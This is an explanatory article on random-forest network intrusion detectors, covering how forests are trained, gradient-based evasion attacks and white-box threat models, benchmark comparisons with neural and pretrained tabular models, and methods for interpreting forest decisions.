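# Random forests as intrusion detectors: reading them, attacking them and choosing a white-box threat model

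## Traffic flows, random forests and gradient attacks

A network intrusion detector is a program that monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when the traffic resembles an attack. Older detectors match traffic against a list of known attack signatures. Machine learning detectors score new traffic with a classifier trained on past traffic that people have labeled as benign or malicious. A common choice is the random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

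Attackers can respond with evasion, changing malicious traffic so that an already trained detector labels it benign. Most research on evasion developed around neural networks, and its standard attacks follow the derivative of the model's error with respect to the input. A random forest has no useful derivative, because its score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. Anyone testing a forest against evasion therefore needs to know which requirements of the standard attacks the forest does not meet.

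### From packets to an alarm

The detectors discussed here classify flows, each of which is a record of one exchange between two hosts. Flow-building software groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, ports and protocol, closes the record when the connection ends or goes idle, and computes summary figures. Suppose a client sends five packets of 60, 60, 400, 60 and 60 bytes, the server answers with four packets of 60, 1500, 900 and 60 bytes, and the exchange takes half a second. The record then holds a duration of 0.5 seconds, five forward packets (those sent by the host that opened the exchange) with a mean size of 128 bytes, four backward packets with a mean size of 630 bytes, and a rate of 18 packets per second. These numbers, in a fixed order, form the feature vector $x$. The classifier receives only $x$, so two different exchanges with the same summary figures get the same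 score.

Real records are longer. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses 82 numeric features per flow, taken from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark of labelled traffic captured over five days. Zaro dropped the addresses, ports and timestamps before training. In a staged benchmark, the attacks come from particular machines at particular hours, so a classifier that memorised an address would score well on the test data but fail on another network.

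The classifier gives each flow a score, here between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Operators usually choose the threshold through the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that set off an alarm. Zaro held back 20,000 benign flows from training and put the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, for a target rate of 1%. On fresh benign flows from the same days, the forest's measured rate was 0.98%. When Zaro instead trained on the earlier part of the traffic and tested on the later part, the rate rose to 1.6%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that increase would raise the number of daily false alarms from about 10,000 to 16,000.

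To evade detection, an attacker has to get the score below the threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. Two detectors can be compared on the attacks they catch only if both run at the same false-positive rate. A summary such as the area under the ROC curve is a poor substitute because it averages over all thresholds, including, as Zaro points out, thresholds that no operator would use.

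### How a tree and a forest are trained

A decision tree is a set of nested threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with one number, the flow goes left or right according to the result, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. Training consists of choosing the tests. The account in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, runs as follows. At a node with $n$ training flows, the algorithm tries many candidate splits, each made of a feature $j$ and a threshold $t$. Flows with $x_j \le t$ go left and the others go right. The algorithm then measures how mixed the labels are on each side. If $p$ is the share of attack flows on one side, the Gini impurity for two classes is

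$$H = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all the flows carry the same label and 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. Entropy, $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, is a common alternative. The candidate's overall quality is the weighted average

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}H_{\text{right}},$$

and the algorithm keeps the split with the smallest $G$.

Suppose a node holds 20 flows, 12 of them attacks. Its Gini impurity is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The test "packet rate above 6" puts ten flows on the high side, nine of them attacks, and ten on the low side, three of them attacks. The two impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, so $G$ is 0.30. The test "packet rate above 8" puts five flows on the high side, all attacks, with an impurity of zero. The low side then holds 15 flows, seven of them attacks, and $G$ is 0.373. The algorithm picks the threshold of 6 because its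 $G$ is lower, even though the threshold of 8 gives one side with only attacks. Entropy ranks the two tests in the same order (0.468 against 0.518, with natural logarithms).

The algorithm repeats this on each side until it reaches a depth limit or runs out of flows to divide. Each leaf's score is the share of attacks among the training flows that ended there, so a tree that stopped after the split at 6 would have leaf scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The search is greedy, which means it takes the best test at each node but doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. It is also unstable, because a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree.

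Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, put that instability to use by growing many trees on varied data and combining them. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample of $N$ flows, picked with replacement from the $N$ training flows. Some flows are picked several times, and about a third are never picked, since the chance of missing a given flow is $(1-1/N)^N$, or roughly 0.37. Then, at every node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features. The default for classification in scikit-learn's *Ensembles* is the square root of the number of features, which gives nine candidates per node for 82 features. Breiman's results depended surprisingly little on this number. Trees that chose from a single random feature at each node had error rates within 1%, on average, of trees that chose from a larger group.

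Why should weaker individual trees make a better classifier? Breiman's explanation has two ingredients. The strength $s$ measures how good the individual trees are: with two classes it is the average of $2P-1$, where $P$ is the share of trees that label a given example correctly. The mean correlation $\bar\rho$ measures how far the trees make the same mistakes. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most

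$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.$$

With a strength of 0.8, cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers this bound from about 17% to under 6%. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, so it is more useful for guiding design than for predicting error. Combining trees still greatly reduced errors in his experiments. On a letter-recognition data set, the individual trees had an average error rate of 19.8%, compared with 3.5% for the forest.

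In Breiman's definition, each tree casts one vote, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' leaf scores. If a leaf score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the average drops a little but no vote changes, so an attacker who can see the output can detect progress under averaging that they would miss under voting.

Boosted-tree methods such as XGBoost build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The trees are usually shallow, and their outputs are added to give the score. A random forest instead grows its trees independently, usually deep, and averages their outputs.

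### A forest small enough to work by hand

Three invented trees illustrate how attacks work. They use three features, each on a scale from 0 to 10: packet rate $r$, forward packet size $s$, and server response size $w$. The detector raises an alarm when the mean of the three leaf scores is at least 0.5. The attack flow has $r=8$, $s=2$ and $w=1$, a fast stream of small packets with small replies.

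| Tree | Rule | Leaf score for the attack flow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 if $r$ is above 6, else 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 if $s$ is below 3, else 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 if $r$ is above 5; otherwise 0.7 if $w$ is below 2, else 0.1 | 0.9 |

The forest's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.867, and the detector raises an alarm. Tree C does not test $w$ for this flow because the packet rate already determines the path. It is often simpler to skip the division and compare the sum of the leaf scores, 2.6, with a threshold of 1.5. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes all tree ensembles, boosted trees as well as forests, as a sum of leaf values compared with a threshold.

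### The evasion problem

Kantchelian and colleagues define optimal evasion as a minimisation. Given a flow $x$, a classifier $c$ and a distance $d$, find the flow $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \ne c(x).$$

For the example forest, this means finding the smallest change that brings the attack flow's score below 0.5. The tester defines "smallest" by choosing a distance, which represents how hard the change is for the attacker. The modified flow with $r=6$, $s=3$ and $w=1$ has leaf scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.467, so the forest raises no alarm. The packet rate has changed by 2 and the forward packet size by 1. The four usual distances measure that change as follows.

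| Distance | Definition | Kind of change it favours | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of features that differ | few features, by any amount | 2 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute differences | few features, small total change | 3 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squared differences | small changes over more features | 2.24 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single difference | many features, each by a little | 2 |

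Under $L_\infty$, the attacker could also have moved $w$ from 1 to 3 without increasing the total distance, since the largest difference would still be 2. Under $L_1$, the same addition increases the distance from 3 to 5, so how robust a detector looks can depend on the norm used.

All but $L_0$ also depend on the features' units. A difference of one byte isn't comparable to a difference of one second, so testers rescale the features first, and readers need to know the scaling to interpret a reported figure. In Zaro's experiments, which measured $L_\infty$ on standardised logarithms of the features, a change of 0.2 roughly doubled a typical feature.

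Many studies fix the size of the change in advance. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest distance the attacker may move, and the tester asks whether any flow within that distance evades the detector. The two versions answer the same question from opposite ends: if the smallest evading change for a flow is larger than $\varepsilon$, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the budgeted version as

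$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the true label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. For an attack flow, raising the loss means lowering the score.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest gradient attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a straight line near the input. If the input changes by a small vector $\eta$, the loss changes by about $\eta^\top \nabla_x L$, where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each feature. When no feature may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises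 the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

An invented linear detector shows how a gradient attack works. It computes $z = 0.5r - 0.5s - 0.2w - 1$ and raises an alarm when $z$ is above zero. The attack flow gives $z = 1.8$. The derivative is positive for the packet rate and negative for both sizes, so the attacker lowers the rate and raises the sizes. A step of $\varepsilon$ in all three features lowers $z$ by $1.2\varepsilon$, so a budget of 1.5 or more is enough to avoid the alarm. The attacker does not have to try out any flows, because the derivatives give the right direction for every feature at once.

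Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why such attacks work so well on models with many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ features and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though each feature still moves by only $\varepsilon$. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a logistic regression model from 1.6% to 99%. The straight-line assumption introduces no error for that model, so FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a single long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

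Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step by many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the input to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each feature to its allowed range. With a budget of 2, for instance, the attack flow's packet rate stays between 6 and 10.

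PGD is the default test because of experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values lay close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from neural networks trained on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR10. A model that survives PGD may still fail against an attacker who searches without gradients, and only that kind of search makes sense for trees.

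Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, identify two assumptions behind FGSM, PGD and related attacks, namely that the attacker has full access to the model and that the model is differentiable. In practice, these attacks also need the derivative to be nonzero, because a zero derivative gives the attacker no direction to move in. Where an assumption fails, attackers can estimate a gradient from repeated queries or use a search method that needs no gradient.

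### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the trained model in full, which means the architecture and all the weights for a neural network, or every split, threshold and leaf value for a forest. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals and can at most send inputs and see the resulting scores or labels.

An attacker without access can also run a transfer attack, computing the change on a substitute model, often one trained for the purpose, and applying it to the target in the hope that both models make similar mistakes. Zaro attacked tree ensembles this way, using FGSM and PGD with gradients from a separately trained neural network. Transfer attacks often work, but only on some inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM examples on a network hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) and fed them to an ordinary network, which misclassified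 40.9% of them. When they attacked an ordinary network of this kind directly, with examples computed on that same network, it misclassified 89.4%. A tester who runs only transfer attacks can therefore badly underestimate how easy a model is to evade.

Whether an attacker knows a model's internals is a separate question from whether the model has a useful gradient. A neural network behind a query interface has a useful gradient, but a black-box attacker cannot compute it. The example forest's rules fit into three lines, and a white-box attacker who has them can work out the exact score of any flow, even though the derivative gives no direction. The rules also show that the score can change only where $r$ crosses 5 or 6, $s$ crosses 3, or $w$ crosses 2. Because the best-known white-box attacks use gradients, testers can easily treat "white-box" and "gradient-based" as synonyms. A tester who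 does so may run PGD on a forest, see nothing happen, and wrongly report that the forest withstands a white-box attacker.

"White box" and "black box" can also describe how easily people can interpret a model. In scikit-learn's documentation, a decision tree is a "white box model" because a person can follow its conditions, while Breiman called the forest a "black box" because its mechanism is hard to understand. A forest of a thousand trees may be impossible to interpret by eye and still be fully white-box to an attacker with a copy of the model file.

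## Why random forests are a common choice for intrusion detection

Researchers who choose a random forest for intrusion detection usually give four reasons: it classifies flow records accurately, accepts features on very different scales, needs little tuning, and takes little computation to train and run on an ordinary processor. Recent experiments support the claims about accuracy and computation fairly well. There is less evidence for the claim about tuning, and some comparisons that favour "trees" tested boosted trees but no random forest.

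### Accuracy on flow records

The most careful comparison is *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026), which tests seven classifiers on four public datasets of 22,544 to 250,000 flows each. Four are tree ensembles: a random forest and the boosted-tree methods XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The other three are neural networks: a plain multilayer perceptron, TabNet (which selects a few features at each processing step) and FT-Transformer (which turns each feature into a vector and relates the vectors to one another). All seven had the same training flows, preprocessing and five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every flow has been tested once.

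Bouke and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of alarms that are real attacks and recall $R$ is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. They computed it separately for attack and benign flows, then averaged the two in proportion to class size. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Random forest | Best tree ensemble | Best neural network |
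|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 98.55 | 98.79 (XGBoost) | 98.07 (FT-Transformer) |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.77 | 99.89 (LightGBM) | 99.19 (FT-Transformer) |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 73.48 | 73.48 (random forest) | 72.29 (FT-Transformer) |
| UNSW-NB15 | 99.00 | 99.33 (XGBoost) | 98.82 (TabNet and FT-Transformer) |

The best tree ensemble beat the best neural network by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Boosted trees did better than the random forest on three of the four datasets, so the forest's lead over the best neural network was 0.2 to 1.2 points.

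Such small differences can still matter to an operator. On CIC-IDS2017, the forest raised false alarms on 0.17% of benign flows and FT-Transformer on 0.95%. With a million benign flows a day, that is 1,700 false alarms against 9,500. FT-Transformer also caught slightly more attacks (99.7% against 99.5%), so part of the gap comes from where each model's alarm threshold lay. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, is also higher for the forest than for FT-Transformer on all four datasets.

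The random forest has the best averaged F1 on CIC-IDS2018, but it detected only 42% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 12% of benign flows. None of the seven models detected more than 44% of the attacks.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, compared XGBoost with TabNet on a dataset of 1.2 million flows from an experimental 5G network. On about 243,000 test flows, XGBoost made 65 errors and TabNet made 134. TabNet also used more than five times as much processor time, nearly all of it in training. They also converted 300 of the flows to text and gave them to Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. It took about ten seconds per flow and reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the two classes) of 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. With two labelled examples in the prompt, it classified every flow as malicious. These results support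 using tree ensembles over models that need more computation, but the experiment didn't include a random forest, so it doesn't show how one would rank.

A forest did comparatively badly on UNSW-NB15 in Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*. Its accuracy was 87.1%, against 95.3% for XGBoost and 93.3% for a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. However, the three figures probably don't describe the same test. If a share $\pi$ of the test flows are attacks, the error rate is

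$$\pi\left[(1-R) + R\left(\tfrac{1}{P}-1\right)\right].$$

The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the share of attacks in the test data, $\pi$, was 55% for the forest but 44% for XGBoost. Either the models were tested on different flows or their metrics were averaged differently, so the results can't establish that a linear model beats a forest on this dataset.

The language models that Rehman and colleagues tried were even less accurate. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters classified 78.5% of 200 flows correctly, with hand-written warning flags in the prompt. On 1,700 flows, a Qwen model with an adjusted alarm threshold caught every attack but raised false alarms on 750 of the 851 benign flows. Both studies used small language models, so their results may not carry over to the largest models of 2026, which would cost more per flow.

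### Unscaled features and default settings

Flow features differ enormously in scale. A duration may be a fraction of a second, while a byte count runs into the millions. People who train neural networks usually rescale such inputs first. A tree doesn't need this, because it only compares each feature with a threshold. For any increasing function $g$, such as the logarithm,

$$x_j \le t \iff g(x_j) \le g(t),$$

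so a tree trained on logarithms can divide the training flows exactly as a tree trained on the raw values does. New flows may occasionally land differently. Common implementations put the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. Between 100 and 10,000 bytes, halfway is 5,050 on the raw scale but 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, and a flow of 2,000 bytes lies above one and below the other.

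Mixed features take a little more work because forests in scikit-learn accept only numbers, so categories such as protocol and service need a numeric code. Rehman and colleagues gave each category its own column of zeros and ones, which turned 42 fields into about 194.

The best evidence on tuning is older and covers tabular data in general. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods, including random forests, with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They tried about 400 random settings per dataset, starting with the defaults. The tree methods performed better no matter how many settings they tried for each model.

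Recent intrusion studies fit that pattern. Bouke and colleagues used the same settings, 200 trees with a maximum depth of 20, on all four datasets. *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (Al-Dahmani, Bin Safwan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 trees of unlimited depth on data from seven kinds of connected device, and the forest averaged 99.5% accuracy. But a good result with one setting doesn't show how much the result would change with another. Breiman's finding that the number of features tried at each node matters little is more direct evidence.

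### Training time, latency and memory

A forest of 200 trees with a maximum depth of 20 classifies a flow by making at most 4,000 comparisons and averaging 200 leaf scores. Bouke and colleagues measured 9 to 37 microseconds per flow for their forest on a single processor core, including feature preparation, so even in the slowest case one core could handle about 27,000 flows per second. Training the forest on 181,000 flows took 62 seconds. LightGBM trained on the same flows in 18 seconds and classified them slightly faster, so speed is not a reason to prefer a forest to boosted trees. Tree ensembles have a clearer speed advantage over neural networks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani measured 0.5 microseconds per flow for XGBoost and 16 for TabNet on the same machine.

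*Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (Nawasra and Abualkibash, 2026) also measured the size of the trained forest. It was about 7.5 MB with all 38 features, 7.3 MB with the best 15, 9.5 MB with six, and 1.5 MB with three. The size depends on how many nodes the trees have, and removing features doesn't always reduce that number. With all 38 features, the forest trained in 1.1 seconds and took 7.5 microseconds per flow.

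A few megabytes is very little for a server or network gateway but more than many microcontrollers have. Nawasra and Abualkibash used only 35,588 flows, after discarding most of the attacks to balance the classes. Deep trees usually grow larger with more data, so a forest trained on millions of flows would probably need more memory.

### Why trees do well on tables

To look for causes, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the data and measured which models lost accuracy. In one experiment, they smoothed the training labels by replacing each with a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples. Light smoothing clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the neural networks. This suggests that the trees used irregular detail that the networks had not learned. In the example forest, tree A's score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 as the packet rate passes 6. A neural network can approximate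 such a jump but tends to learn a smoother slope.

They also found that tables contain many uninformative features. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when they removed up to half the features, starting with those that a random forest ranked least important. Uninformative features hurt plain neural networks more. Nawasra and Abualkibash got similar results on network traffic. Their forest scored 0.9744 on the Matthews correlation coefficient with 15 of the 38 features and 0.9747 with all of them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. However, the 23 discarded features may have duplicated information in the others rather than being uninformative.

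A further explanation concerns rotation, which mixes the columns of a table without losing information. Take the packet rate $r$ and forward packet size $s$ of the example forest, and replace them with

$$u = \frac{r+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{r-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

Tree A's test, $r > 6$, becomes $u+v > 8.49$. A tree that tests $u$ and $v$ one at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of many splits. A plain neural network doesn't have this problem, because its first layer computes weighted sums of all the inputs. If $W$ holds the weights and $Q$ is a rotation, then $Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx)$, so the weights $WQ^\top$ give the same result on the rotated data.

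A neural network's flexibility in combining features becomes a disadvantage when the original columns are meaningful. The network has to learn which combinations matter, and uninformative features add many useless ones. A tree starts from individual columns, which suits flow records because each column measures something specific, such as a duration or a packet count.

Bouke and colleagues also point to the uneven scales and skewed distributions of flow features, but they did not test that explanation. The results of Grinsztajn and colleagues make it plausible for network traffic but don't prove it, because their benchmark excluded streams and time series and used balanced classes.

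### Pretrained tabular models

Since 2022, pretrained tabular models have become serious competitors to trees. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. Given labelled rows and the rows to classify, it makes predictions without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports more mixed results. On eight clinical datasets, the newer TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four and lower on four. The four where it scored lower include two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). It is therefore no longer safe to assume that trees generally perform best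 on tabular data.

On device traffic, the forest is still ahead of TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model, in the one direct comparison here. Al-Dahmani and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.2% for TabPFN-2.5, which made more than five times as many errors as the forest. They gave it only a sample of their 3.6 million records because it works best with fewer than 10,000. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives a limit of 500,000 rows for TabICL, another pretrained model, and the 5G dataset is more than twice that size. Al-Dahmani and colleagues also kept the hour and minute of each record as features, which can reveal the schedule of staged attacks.

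They nevertheless recommend TabPFN for a fast first check, because it classified 10,000 records in 0.02 seconds and the forest took 0.82. The TabPFN time needs confirmation, because it implies two microseconds per record for a network of at least 18 layers that must also process the labelled sample. In *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026), the random forest was faster. On a small training sample with three classes, it took 0.8 seconds for training and inference, and TabPFN took 2.3. With 15 classes, the forest took 3.1 seconds and TabPFN 39.6, although the researchers attributed much of this gap to an unfinished TabPFN extension.

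### Documented use and claims of popularity

Papers on intrusion detection routinely describe tree ensembles as dominant, and Rehman and colleagues call classifiers trained on flow tables the dominant pattern in practice. Such papers usually support these statements by citing other research, which shows that researchers often use forests but not how often operators do. The comparisons above all used public datasets, and commercial vendors publish little about their models.

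The open-source detector aRGus is designed for hospitals, schools and small organisations. In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Isidoro Román (2026) describes its embedded model, which is a random forest. He trained separate forests for different kinds of threat and translated three of them into C++. Classification takes between 0.24 and 1.06 microseconds, and the intended hardware costs 150 to 200 dollars.

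The forests use 40 features, but the software can compute only 28 and fills in the rest with −9999. Since every threshold lies between 0 and 5.1, a flow always goes left at a split on a missing feature. The forest therefore handles −9999 like a very low measurement, although Isidoro Román considers the value uninformative. In the example forest, a missing packet rate would lower the attack flow's score from 0.867 to 0.6.

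On recorded traffic from a 2011 botnet, aRGus reached an F1 of 0.9985. The tests ran in virtual machines, and a later check suggests that the forest contributed little. The system uses the higher of two scores, one from the forest and one from hand-written rules. When Isidoro Román compared its output with the botnet labels, the forest's score averaged only 0.07, and the rules accounted for the detections. He also credits the forest with removing false alarms that the rules raise, but taking the higher score cannot explain this, because the result is never below the rules' score. aRGus shows that a forest can be small and fast enough for cheap hardware, but its value as a detector on a live network remains unproven.

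### The case against forests

Many intrusion benchmarks are so easy that high scores don't justify choosing one model over another. In the 5G experiment, XGBoost and TabNet both scored about 0.99 on every measure, so the choice between them depended on the resources each needed. When scores are this high, a quirk of the dataset can matter more than the model. In UNSW-NB15, for example, a single packet-header field nearly separates the classes. High overall scores can also hide poor results on rare attacks. Al-Dahmani and colleagues' forest identified attack types with 99.4% accuracy, but its F1 for scanning, which makes up 0.8% of the attack records, was only 69.8%.

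A comparison on flow records also leaves out information that other models could use, such as the order of the packets. A neural network that reads packets in sequence could distinguish two exchanges with identical summary figures. Bouke and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that deep learning helps with packet sequences and raw packets, although trees dominate on flow tables.

Neural networks can be competitive on flow tables too. Butt, Hotho and Schlör (2026), in *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested 17 combinations of models on samples from three datasets of NetFlow records, a widely used flow format. One was a transformer, a type of neural network, trained from start to finish on the detection task. In the other 16, a neural network first converted each flow into a new set of numbers, which a conventional classifier then used.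 The transformer tied for the best average rank, and a random forest using the output of TabICL, one of these neural networks, came third. The transformer had a higher F1 than this forest on UNSW-NB15 (0.834 against 0.700) and CIC-IDS2018 (0.883 against 0.850), but a lower one on CIDDS (0.864 against 0.883). The study did not test a forest trained directly on the flow features, the kind most intrusion studies use, so it does not show whether the transformer would beat one.

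## What can be read from a forest and what cannot

Researchers also choose forests because they can be inspected. Owezarski (2023), in *Investigating adversarial attacks against Random Forest-based network attack detection systems*, chose a random forest partly because its trees provide information about how it reaches a decision. Vacher and Owezarski (2023), in *A controversial study on Random Forest Accuracy for Attack Detection*, had every split and threshold of their forest but concluded that nobody could explain its decisions. These positions are compatible because people can inspect any part of a forest of realistic size, but it can have far too many parts to read.

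### From one path to a whole forest

A path through a single tree is a readable rule. For the attack flow, the path through tree B is "if the forward packet size is below 3, the score is 0.8", and an analyst can judge whether that makes sense. The example forest is small enough to merge into one exact rule: the forest raises an alarm if $r$ is above 6, or if $s$ is below 3 and either $r$ is above 5 or $w$ is below 2. Computing the score in 12 regions is enough to find this rule, because the thresholds divide $r$ into three intervals and $s$ and $w$ into two each.

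Vacher and Owezarski's forest had 80 trees with up to 15 tests on each path, trained on about 2.3 million flows from CIC-IDS2017 with 70 features. Scoring one flow therefore takes up to 1,200 tests. Even if the forest used only one threshold per feature, it would divide the possible flows into $2^{70}$ regions (about $10^{21}$). A computer can score a flow in microseconds, but there are too many regions to list. Analysts therefore use summaries, which either rank the features for the whole model or divide the score of one flow among its features.

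### Ranking the features

The most common ranking comes free with training. Each split lowers the Gini impurity, and impurity importance credits that reduction to the feature in the test:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{\text{nodes testing } j}\frac{n_v}{N}\,(H_v - G_v).$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $n_v/N$ is the share of the training flows that reach node $v$, $H_v$ is the impurity before the split and $G_v$ is the weighted impurity after it. In the earlier example, the split on packet rate lowered the impurity from 0.48 to 0.30. If that node held a tenth of the training flows, packet rate would receive a credit of 0.018.

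Nawasra and Abualkibash call these estimates "reliable" and used them to choose their smaller feature sets. Their forest's good results with 15 features show that those features were sufficient, but not that the ranking was right, since a different 15 might have worked as well.

Impurity importance favours features with many possible thresholds. Suppose two of four flows are labelled as attacks at random, so that no feature is related to the labels. A yes-or-no flag that is set on two of the flows allows one split, which lowers the impurity by 0.167 on average. A serial number allows three thresholds, and the best of them lowers it by 0.278 on average. In *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) removed such a serial number, the column FlowID, from data on drone networks after seeing its effect in the feature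 importances of an earlier study.

Another weakness is that the calculation uses the training data. Deep trees make many late splits that fit chance patterns in the training sample, and the features in those splits are credited with importance they would not have on new traffic.

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests, avoids this problem. The tester shuffles one column of the test data and measures how far accuracy falls. Suppose the example forest's test data consist of ten copies of the attack flow and ten of a benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=5$. Shuffling $r$ gives about half of the benign flows a packet rate of 8, which sets off false alarms and lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Shuffling $s$ or $w$ changes scores but no decisions, so both features get an importance of zero even though the forest uses them.

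Correlated features distort both measures. If two columns carry the same information, the trees sometimes use one and sometimes the other, so the impurity importance is divided between them. Shuffling only one column has little effect on the model's performance because the other still carries the information. Zarkadis and Douligeris dropped features with a correlation of 0.7 or more before they explained their model. That makes the ranking easier to interpret, but the explanation then applies to a model with fewer features.

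Vacher and Owezarski removed features from the data, starting with the highest in the impurity ranking, and retrained the forest. They were puzzled that removing any one of these lowered accuracy by only 0.01, and that removing 20 sometimes made no significant difference. They took this as evidence that the "important" features were not essential. Redundancy among the features probably explains much of what they found. However, their forest's accuracy was 0.9986, so a drop of 0.01 means about eight times as many errors. Overall accuracy also hides errors on rare attacks. Botnet flows make up 0.07% of the dataset, and the forest missed 63% of them, so losing a feature needed only for botnets would hardly change overall accuracy.

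### Dividing up the score of one flow

An analyst looking at an alarm wants to know why the flow scored so high. One way to explain the score is to use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. SHAP compares the flow with a reference and divides the difference in score among the features.

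An explanation that uses the benign flow above as its reference has to account for the rise in the example forest's score from 0.2 to 0.867. Calculating it requires the score of every mixture of the two flows.

| Features taken from the attack flow | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | no |
| $r$ | 0.667 | yes |
| $s$ | 0.400 | no |
| $w$ | 0.400 | no |
| $r$ and $s$ | 0.867 | yes |
| $r$ and $w$ | 0.667 | yes |
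| $s$ and $w$ | 0.600 | yes |
| all three | 0.867 | yes |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score when it switches from its benign value to its attack value, taken over all the orders in which the features could switch. Packet rate adds 0.467 if it switches before $w$ and 0.267 if it switches after. Each case covers half of the orders, so its value is 0.367. Forward packet size adds 0.2 in every order. Server response size adds 0.2 if it switches before $r$ and nothing afterwards, so its value is 0.1. The three values add up to 0.667, the full difference between the two scores. For $d$ features, the general formula is

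$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have their attack values and the rest have their reference values.

Attributions depend on the reference, so an attribution printed without its reference is incomplete. A benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=1$ scores 0.4. With this flow as the reference, the same attack flow has attributions of 0.267 for $r$, 0.2 for $s$ and zero for $w$.

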